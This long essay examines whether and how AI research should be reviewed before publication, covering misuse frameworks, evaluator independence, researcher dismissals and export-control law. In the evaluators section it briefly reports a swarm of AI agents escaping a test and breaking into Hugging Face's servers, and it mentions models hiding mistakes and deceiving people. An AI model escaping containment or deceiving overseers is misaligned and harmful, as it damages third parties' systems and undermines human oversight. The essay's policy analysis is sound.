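Shevlane and Dafoe make a more basic objection. They accept that a result does less harm if criminals could discover it themselves or get it from one another, but they don't accept this excuse when the other source is a fellow researcher's paper. They say authors should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They apply the same test to the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print.

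In the model of ten groups, a group that withholds a method when nobody else would gains less than seven months of delay, so each can truthfully say that its own restraint achieves little. If eight of them follow the same rule, they gain two and a half years. If all eight reason separately and publish, they lose most of that delay, even though each was right about the effect of acting alone.

This is a good answer to researchers who could all be covered by one rule, but it is weaker against the two groups outside the system, because a decision by the other eight will not be "rolled out" to them. Shevlane and Dafoe go too far in leaving all future publications out of the calculation. A reviewer should ignore what the groups under review would have published, since the rule can change that, and count what everyone else is likely to publish. For a voice-cloning tool, the outsiders might be a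 few hobbyists whom the field could persuade to wait. For a cheaper way to train large models, they may include a foreign company that has strong reasons to publish and is unlikely to be persuaded to wait.

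## What withholding costs defenders and safety research

A delay that keeps a result from criminals also keeps it from the people trying to stop them. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on which group would have made better use of the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe broke this comparison into steps and expected the answer to vary a lot between fields.

### Who would use the paper

Five questions cover most of their framework:

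1. Would attackers have the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another?
2. Could attackers use it? They have to come across the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack needs.
3. Would defenders learn anything? A paper that reveals a hidden weakness can help them a lot, especially if it gets more people working on the problem. A warning about a danger that everyone can already see helps very little.
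4. Is there a fix? Defenders may be able to repair the weakness, or at least detect attacks. For some dangers, such as nuclear bombs, no good defence exists.
5. Can the fix spread? A company can change its own website in one go, but other fixes need millions of people to act.

The last two questions can matter more than the rest. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, and hotels and offices would have had to do that one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The researcher came from computer security, where people are used to publishing flaws because a repair can reach most users over the internet.

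Each part of a release matters most to people who could use it but not produce it themselves. The idea matters most to highly skilled groups that were close to finding it. The code matters more to people with less skill, since experts could write their own after reading the paper. The weights matter to people who can't afford to train the model. A reviewer who removes the code and weights therefore protects the public from misuse by amateurs, but does little to stop a well-funded laboratory.

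In the table below, the columns on software flaws and voice cloning follow Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning. The last column applies the same questions to a better optimizer, such as Muon.

| | Software flaw | Voice-cloning method | General training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Few could invent it, but more could copy it from a paper | Criminals rarely would, but leading companies often would |
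| Could they use it? | Yes, especially with ready-made attack code | Yes, with the code | Only if they train models |
| Would defenders learn anything? | Yes, they learn what to repair | Perhaps how to detect fake voices | They can train better models too, but learn of no particular weakness |
| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Only a partial one | There is no flaw to fix |
| Can it spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, because people have to change their habits | Does not apply |

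The answers support telling a program's makers about a software flaw first and everyone else once a fix is ready, as in the PHP embargo.

Voice cloning is harder to defend against. Criminals have used a fake voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. A software update can't change that habit, and most people wouldn't want to give it up. Software could try to detect fake voices, but it would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes raise false alarms. Attackers can also test their fakes against a detector and keep the ones that pass. Filtering articles from Grover, a news-writing model, in this way made the remaining ones harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

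Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They add that the main defenders will sometimes be large technology companies, which could probably have discovered the result themselves and so need the paper less.

Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of research, so a paper could be bad for security and still worth publishing. It also leaves out races between companies or countries, which are the main concern of anyone trying to limit acceleration. In an appendix, they suggest how to adapt the framework to accidents. Careless users take the place of attackers, and the main defence is fixing the technology itself. By that reasoning, withholding a training method from a careless company could do some good, but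 it would also keep the method from safety researchers who might have found its flaws.

### What computer security researchers would say

Many computer security researchers would object to so much secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military code should stay safe even if the enemy steals its design. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and somebody else may find it. Publishing it pushes the makers to repair it and teaches other designers what to avoid. Papers describing attacks were once controversial at security conferences but are now common.

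Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can slow an attacker down, and object mainly to relying on this. They also prefer delaying publication to allow time for repairs over publishing immediately. Drawing on the security expert Bruce Schneier, they note that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the flaws that are found.

This argument is persuasive for publishing flaws in existing AI systems, such as a trick that makes a chatbot reveal private data. It is much less persuasive for a new training method, which is not a flaw in an existing product that an attacker could find. If review treated both the same way, either defenders would lose useful warnings or powerful methods would be published after a short delay at most.

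### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Separating the two would be easier if safety research and capability research were different activities. Often the same paper is both.

Training with human feedback is the best-known case. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly because it is hard to write down exactly what we want an AI system to do. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same approach then helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for a mass audience, which brought a great deal of money into the field.

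A method for making AI do what people want also made AI much more useful. It is hard to say whether publishing it was a mistake, because if its inventors had kept it secret, the AI boom might have started later, or companies might have sold models that were just as powerful but worse behaved.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has a similar problem, because an engineer who understands why a model fails can often make it work better. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year, a Stanford-led group used tests based on this idea to design H3, a possible alternative to the Transformer's way of relating words. Goodfire, an interpretability company working with OpenAI, says it aims to monitor, debug and align training runs there, according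 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Debugging a training run may make the model safer, more capable or both.

Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Methods that testers find for drawing out a dangerous ability may also draw out other abilities, and a good test gives developers a target. But developers can usually learn little about how to build a stronger model from the finding itself, for example that a model hid its mistakes in a certain share of trials.

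Research that identifies what is wrong with a model is mostly useful for safety, while a technique for changing how models learn is likely to be useful for both safety and capabilities.

### Publishing it anyway, or keeping it secret

People who want to publish safety research argue that a technique protects nobody unless the companies building dangerous systems use it, and they can't use a technique they have never heard of. Publishing also gives others a chance to find mistakes in the technique before anyone depends on it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic before he moved there from DeepMind. He writes in *Career update* that they thought safety should not be a competitive advantage.

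People on the other side think almost any insight into AI could speed up a race that ends in disaster. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an essay written after GPT-4 came out, praises DeepMind for apparently publicising its achievements less than it could have. It advises readers against working on capabilities at all, but says those who do should choose employers likely to keep the results private.

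The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, applied this thinking to its own safety research. In November 2018 it announced that most of its new work would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Its leaders worried that a clearer understanding of how AI works would help people build it as well as control it. They also wanted their researchers to think freely, without asking at each step whether an idea was safe to share.

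Two years later, MIRI's leaders said the research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed and that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The institute later turned mostly to public communication and policy.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because MIRI's problems were extremely hard and open projects fail too. The policy may even have achieved its aim, since there is no sign that MIRI's secret work sped up AI. But outsiders can't tell whether there was anything dangerous to hide. They also couldn't correct MIRI's mistakes during the work or reuse the parts that were sound. Donors had to judge the research mostly by the researchers' reputations.

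### What review would cost safety researchers

MIRI chose these costs for itself. A review system would impose similar ones on people who might not agree to them.

The most obvious effect of withholding papers for review is delay. If four research groups each build on the previous group's paper, and every paper waits sixty days for a decision, the last result appears eight months later than it otherwise would. The delay would matter most in fields that move quickly, and a safety technique can go out of date when companies change how they build models.

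Mistakes would also last longer. If a reviewer removes the method or the code, other groups will struggle to replicate the result. Readers then have to trust the result without checking it, and a company might rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. Restricted access would help a little, but it would probably go to people with well-known employers. A student or a researcher in a poor country, who might have seen the mistake, would be less likely to qualify.

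Review would also hurt researchers' careers. A scientist quoted by the Financial Times said that not being able to publish is "a career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, and some researchers left DeepMind because of its publishing restrictions. Companies can make up for this with high salaries, but universities mostly can't. If reviewers often delayed safety papers, young academics might sensibly choose another subject.

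Reviewers would gain a lot of power, because they would see everyone's best results early and could delay the ones that embarrassed them. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on, which outsiders need to know to hold the laboratories to account. A reviewer employed by a laboratory could decide how much of its work outsiders see.

None of these drawbacks justifies rejecting review in every case. A sixty-day wait is a small sacrifice to keep usable attack instructions away from criminals. But three recent disputes at AI companies suggest that the problem of power, at least, is real.

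### The evaluators' right to publish

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

The terms discussed in private were more restrictive, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They included measures to keep trade secrets from rivals, such as having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone from being embedded at two laboratories at once.

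According to Stan, until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew could choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and sign off reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

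The companies' worry is reasonable, since an evaluator who works with several laboratories would be unusually well placed to spread their secrets. Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). The harder problem is that readers may need to know a trade secret to judge a model's risk. For instance, how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people.

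Earlier reports by METR show how the terms have changed:

- **GPT-5, 2025:** OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation. Sato, who worked on it, said that OpenAI's cuts included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.
- **Several companies, early 2026:** The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They could still cut or anonymise their private information, and METR did not always tell readers when they did. A company could also leave without anyone announcing it.
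- **The Hugging Face break-in, August 2026:** METR investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. It took no payment and had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files to work from, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could remove private information, but METR said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

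Letting companies withdraw quietly may be worse than letting them cut material from reports. If companies with bad results dropped out and those with good results stayed, readers would get too favorable a picture of the industry even if every published report were accurate.

METR's statements that the cuts did not matter are useful evidence, since its staff saw the full material. But the company being evaluated decides whether to invite METR back. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators' work but thought their access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted something closer to the US board that investigates plane crashes, which does not need an airline's permission.

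More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter saying that evaluators should keep full editorial control. They also wanted companies to use several evaluators at once and let them explain where they disagree.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

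Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Under the agreements, the reviewer can cut material only for a stated reason, and the author can tell readers that something is missing. This is a sensible rule for any kind of review because it makes confidentiality harder to use as a pretext for cutting material. But readers still can't judge the missing evidence, and OpenAI is still reviewing reports about itself.

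### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

During those talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the dismissed employees' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang, a programme manager, said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her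 access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI models' behaviour could still be monitored. The three said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also denied telling journalists about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

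OpenAI rejected this account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules, but did not say publicly what they were.

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. OpenAI may have had legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. But OpenAI gave no details that anyone could check, while the researchers described some of the events behind the accusations.

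The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so it did not end that work. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up, which is harder to check because there is no record of what people decide not to say. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may decide that talking to an evaluator is too risky. A review system that punishes people for sharing dangerous results would have the same effect unless its rules were clear and it explained its decisions.

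### The paper about ChatGPT

DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, made by its competitor OpenAI, for a reason unrelated to danger. The case comes from the Financial Times' 2025 report on DeepMind's stricter publication policy. ITdaily says the company stopped some papers about flaws in other firms' AI systems because it did not want to seem "hostile". Berkowitz writes in *Shifting Tides* that DeepMind also blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4.

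DeepMind replied that it follows responsible disclosure policies for security flaws, which means warning the affected company before publishing. It also said it still shares a lot of research.

A responsible disclosure policy would explain a delay, but not a permanent block. Both accounts could be partly true if DeepMind generally publishes security research and made an exception here. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI learned about the weaknesses privately. If it did, its customers may have lost little.

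If the report is accurate, this is almost the opposite of what Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would support. ChatGPT's weaknesses already existed, OpenAI could change its own product centrally, and other developers could have checked their models for the same problems. A reviewer worried about misuse might have asked for a few months' delay, but one worried about the company's image had a reason to stop the paper altogether.

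### Would an exemption for safety research work?

Supporters of review can answer many of these complaints by exempting safety research or promising it a quick decision. If reviewers had two weeks instead of sixty days, and authors could publish once the time ran out, the four groups in the earlier example would lose eight weeks instead of eight months. Anthropic already seems to follow a rough version of the exemption. As far as Carlini could tell, it publishes safety research but not its work on training its best models.

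Someone still has to decide what counts as safety research, and authors would have a reason to apply the label broadly. The inventors of a cheaper training method could truthfully say that it lets small safety groups run bigger experiments, and almost every capability paper could make a similar claim.

Employers, by contrast, are tempted to call a safety finding they dislike a trade secret, and sometimes the claim will be true. An independent panel would have less reason to be dishonest, but it would need to see confidential material, and its members might disagree as often as the safety researchers in *TASTE* did.

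Judging a paper by its contents would be more practical than going by its label. A report on flaws in an existing system could be published without review, except for working attack instructions, which can wait until the flaws are fixed. A new training method would go to a reviewer, even if safety researchers invented it. The authors could appeal to someone outside their company and say publicly that they were waiting.

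Under this rule, DeepMind's researchers could have published their ChatGPT paper after a short delay, and evaluators could report bad news about a company without its approval. Training with human feedback would have gone to review. A reviewer concerned only with misuse would probably have approved it, since making a chatbot more polite does little to help criminals. A reviewer trying to slow AI progress would have had good reason to withhold it, even though it is one of the main techniques for making AI systems behave. Sharing it privately with the leading companies would not have solved the problem, because the companies that most needed it for safety were also the ones the reviewer wanted to slow down.

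## What the law lets governments review or suppress

An author who disagrees with a reviewer can post the paper online anyway, unless a law or a contract prevents it. Governments have several legal powers that could make review compulsory, but lawmakers designed most of them for weapons, patents or exports, and few would cover an ordinary machine learning paper.

### Prior restraint in the United States

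The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. The Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

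In 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the government stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a scheme for classifying AI research would have to meet that standard whenever the government tried to stop a publication. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even one of human extinction. They think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, so they had no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

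A government would find it easier to show direct and immediate damage from research that enables misuse than from research that accelerates AI development. A paper with working instructions for breaking into hospital computers could cause such damage. A better optimizer does harm only if other people use it to build a dangerous system and then fail to control it, perhaps years later. A judge could find each of these steps plausible and still decide that the damage was neither direct nor immediate.

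More evidence of harm would help the government's case. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential. A government lawyer could now point to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but would still have to connect a particular paper to a similar future incident.

Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system, in which people apply for permission. Such a system needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government must prove that a refusal is justified. The secrecy order that Davida received in 1978 would have fallen well short of these requirements.

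Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow governments to require a license to release an AI model, partly because safety tests examine what a model does. Prepublication review of papers would be harder to defend in court, because reviewers would be judging what the author wrote. Courts usually uphold restrictions on the content of speech only if the restrictions are narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

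One precedent partly supports the government. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But that ban covered help given directly to named groups, whereas a paper on a public website is addressed to everyone, and most of its readers have done nothing wrong.

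### The hydrogen bomb article

The "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act is the nearest thing to compulsory secrecy for private research. Under the Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

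In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that the writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Virology reviewers face the same problem when a paper combines information that is all already in print.

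A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional. The newspaper's letter also made the order pointless, just as independent rediscovery makes a reviewer's decision to suppress a result pointless.

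The government has applied the doctrine to other private work, including a laser process for enriching uranium. Secrecy News, a newsletter about government secrecy, first reported that this was the only such case, then corrected itself after an official remembered at least one more.

The Atomic Energy Act would cover a machine learning paper only if the paper contained nuclear weapons information. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's answers could count as such information, and that published weights might be born secret if users could extract it from them. The Act would not cover a paper about an architecture or an optimizer, however much the paper helped someone train such a model.

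Congress could pass a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher see as a useful precedent. They say that no agency has the authority to classify private AI research without new legislation. The law would have to define what is secret, which would be harder for AI methods than for nuclear weapon design, a narrow subject that few scientists come across by accident.

An agency would also struggle to keep its rules up to date. A major federal regulation normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another review of up to 90 days. These steps can take eight months, not counting the time spent drafting the rule. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI agency from some of them.

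### Patents and government research

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The Patent Office used this law to issue Davida's order. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it.

The Act applies only to people who apply for a patent. Many machine learning researchers never do, and those who do can publish first, because American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply. A secrecy order issued after publication would achieve very little. The Act could still matter for companies, which sometimes apply for patents on methods they have not yet made public.

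Government-funded research comes under NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in 1985. It tells agencies to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify them if national security requires control. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, by two former NSABB members, explains that this leaves no option between unrestricted publication and classification unless export controls apply. An embargo or a restricted-access scheme for university research would fit badly with that policy, though a president could replace it without asking Congress.

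Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. They therefore can't classify the results of experiments that an AI company pays for itself, unless the company is working for the government. They also can't classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

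### Export controls

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. Showing the technology to a foreign colleague in California may also require one, because the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country.

BIS can act quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the restrictions about three weeks later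 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. No court had to approve it first. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the letter was lawful, because someone who sends a question to a model never receives its weights or code. An unpublished training method would be easier to restrict legally, because a company that explains the method to a foreign engineer does transfer the technology.

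The export rules do not cover technology that is available to the public without restrictions, and posting it on an open website is enough to qualify. Submitting a manuscript to a journal in the hope of publishing it is also exempt. So the government might stop a company from describing a method to its foreign employees, but the rules would no longer apply once the company had published the method without restrictions.

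Export controls also exempt fundamental research that researchers intend to publish, but the terms of this exemption could complicate voluntary review. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons, and regain it once those restrictions end. A sponsor may check a paper for trade secrets without affecting the exemption, but review by a board with the power to withhold results for national security could end it. A university that joined such a scheme might then need licences for foreign students to work on projects involving controlled technology. Anyone designing a review scheme would want BIS to settle this question first.

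The government cannot easily use sanctions law to get around the exemptions. The president has broad emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

### Bernstein's encryption program

For years the government treated encryption code differently from other published material. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued.

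The Justice Department warned in 1978 that using arms export rules to control privately developed ideas about cryptography was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1996, a district court ruled that Bernstein's source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. A panel of appeals judges agreed, two to one, in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein largely won in practice, but other courts do not have to follow the panel's decision.

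Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but that judges may consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it. Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI and expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write them down and discuss them with one another, but not model weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read.

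If they are right, American law gives the most protection to the research paper, the part of a release that matters most for acceleration. A government could probably restrict the weights of a model such as GPT-2 more easily than the paper explaining to other laboratories how to build one.

### Grants and contracts

A government has more freedom to restrict publication when the author has agreed to review. The Central Intelligence Agency requires its officers to agree that, for the rest of their lives, they will submit anything they write about the agency for review. Frank Snepp, a former officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made Snepp hand over the profits. A contract for prepublication review can therefore be enforceable even when the text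 contains no classified information.

Agencies could put similar terms in research grants, such as the sixty-day clause in Adleman's grant, or in contracts with companies that sell AI to the government. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government may not use its funding to control what an organisation says outside the programme it is paying for. A defence contract might cover papers from the contracted work, but a clause covering everything a company publishes would be much easier to challenge.

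Employers have the most freedom to review or suppress papers, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. But if officials threatened companies to make them review their employees' papers, a court could treat the threat as government censorship. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent intimidating notices to book distributors, even though the commission could not ban books itself.

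### Who falls through the gap

The American government's legal power to review or suppress a paper depends heavily on who wrote it. Suppose three people independently invent the same optimizer, which has no direct military use.

| Tool | Employee of an AI company | University researcher with a federal grant | Independent programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born secret doctrine | No | No | No |
| Classification | Only for government work | Possible in principle, but unlikely for basic research | No |
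| Invention secrecy order | Only if the company applies for a patent | Only if someone applies for a patent | Only if the programmer applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Might limit sharing before publication | Mostly exempt | Exempt after posting it publicly |
| Contract or grant terms | Yes, if the employer or a government contract requires review | Yes, if the grant requires review | No |
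| Court order against publishing | Very hard to get | Very hard to get | Very hard to get |

An independent programmer who develops an optimizer can post it without asking anyone. A company can do the same if its managers agree, even if it has more computing power than any university. The government has no general right to see private research before publication, so it would first have to learn about the result some other way and then persuade a judge to block publication.

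New legislation could require companies to submit their research to an agency before publication. Courts might accept this requirement more readily than a power to block papers, and it would at least give the government a chance to ask for a delay.

### The Dutch licence for the bird flu paper

The Dutch government has used export controls more directly against a paper. In 2012 it told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised H5N1 manuscript to *Science* in the United States. The virus was on the European Union's list of controlled items because of its potential as a weapon. Fouchier applied under protest, and the government gave him a licence within days.

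Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, challenged the requirement. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem decided that neither exemption applied. The court found that the research was not basic enough because it had a practical goal. It also found that Fouchier had used published methods but had made new choices and reached a new result, which was not yet public.

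An appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether researchers in Fouchier's position need a licence. The case therefore set a worrying example for European scientists without giving them a clear rule. It also showed that an export ministry could have real power over a paper. Unlike the NSABB, which could only give advice, the Dutch government could have refused the licence.

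The current EU export control regulation, from 2021, covers sending controlled technology electronically to someone outside the EU or making it available to them online. The 2025 version of the control list does not include general methods for training AI models, so a paper about a better optimizer would not need a licence. The list does include technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences, with an exception for reporting security flaws. A paper about automated hacking could therefore need a licence.

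Member states can add items to their own lists for reasons of public security. If a state added training methods, a court that followed the Haarlem court's reasoning might well refuse to treat work on an optimizer as basic research, because making training cheaper is a practical goal. But the researchers might have colleagues in another country who could publish the same method.

The United Kingdom also controls electronic transfers of listed technology, but its Export Control Act 2002 explicitly protects publication. Ministers may not restrict ordinary scientific communication, or stop people from making information public, more than is necessary. A minister could argue that withholding attack instructions meets that test, but would find it harder to justify withholding a general method that foreign laboratories may soon discover anyway.

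### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running a model abroad if the model contained restricted technology, but would not cover giving foreigners access to a model through a website or app. The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and modifying malicious software by themselves.

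The AI entries are part of a draft revision that would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the export ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

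Technology that is already public through academic papers or open-source releases would be exempt. This makes sense as export policy, since a licence can't recover a method that anyone can download. But the exemption gives developers a reason to publish early. A company that expects the government to restrict its new training method could publish the method first and then use it in a foreign data centre without a licence.

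The incentive to publish early is probably modest for a company with a valuable secret, because publishing would also give the method to its competitors. It would matter more to a company such as DeepSeek, which already publishes many of its methods and might publish them sooner. The American and European exemptions for public information create the same incentive whenever a government is about to add something to its control list.

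How far the exemption reaches depends largely on how Chinese officials treat the first publication. If they follow the Dutch government's approach, they would not consider a restricted method public until the paper appears, so releasing it to foreign readers could itself need a licence. The exemption would then protect people who repeat a published result, but not the person who first reveals it. Officials can also put pressure on companies privately. AsiaOne cites an earlier Reuters report that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

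### New AI laws and proposals

The best-known AI laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 regulate models rather than research papers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply that year, exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Both laws require companies to disclose more about their models, but neither requires anyone to submit a paper for approval.

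American officials have also begun to examine powerful models before release. Semafor reports that they have asked leading laboratories to submit their strongest models 30 days in advance, under a framework whose details the White House does not plan to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says that a bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 tries to add the accountability missing from the executive order behind the government's current approach. This is a kind of prepublication review, but it covers finished models, so a company could publish the training method while officials were still testing the model.

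The newest American export rule, which BIS (2026) issued on 15 November, is meant to stop people from getting around chip restrictions by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Some less prominent bill may cover research papers, but these measures suggest that governments find it easier to regulate chips and models, which they can count and test, than to regulate ideas.

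## Proposed review schemes and how each would handle a paper

Several groups have designed ways to review AI research before publication. Their proposals range from nonbinding advice for conferences to a treaty that would make it a crime to publish some methods.

### Advice for researchers and conferences

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, which came out of two years of workshops and consultations:

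- Researchers should explain in each paper what is new, what might follow from it, and how much computing power they used.
- Researchers should make a habit of discussing possible consequences with colleagues.
- Research leaders should look for risks while a project is still an idea.
- Research leaders should praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have thought about consequences.
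- Conferences and journals should run a separate review of papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

Only the last of these is prepublication review. A panel from several fields would look for a safe way to publish a worrying paper, such as removing details, staging the release or giving the code only to vetted people. The panel should not rely on the authors' account of the risks, because authors who feared rejection would leave out the worst ones.

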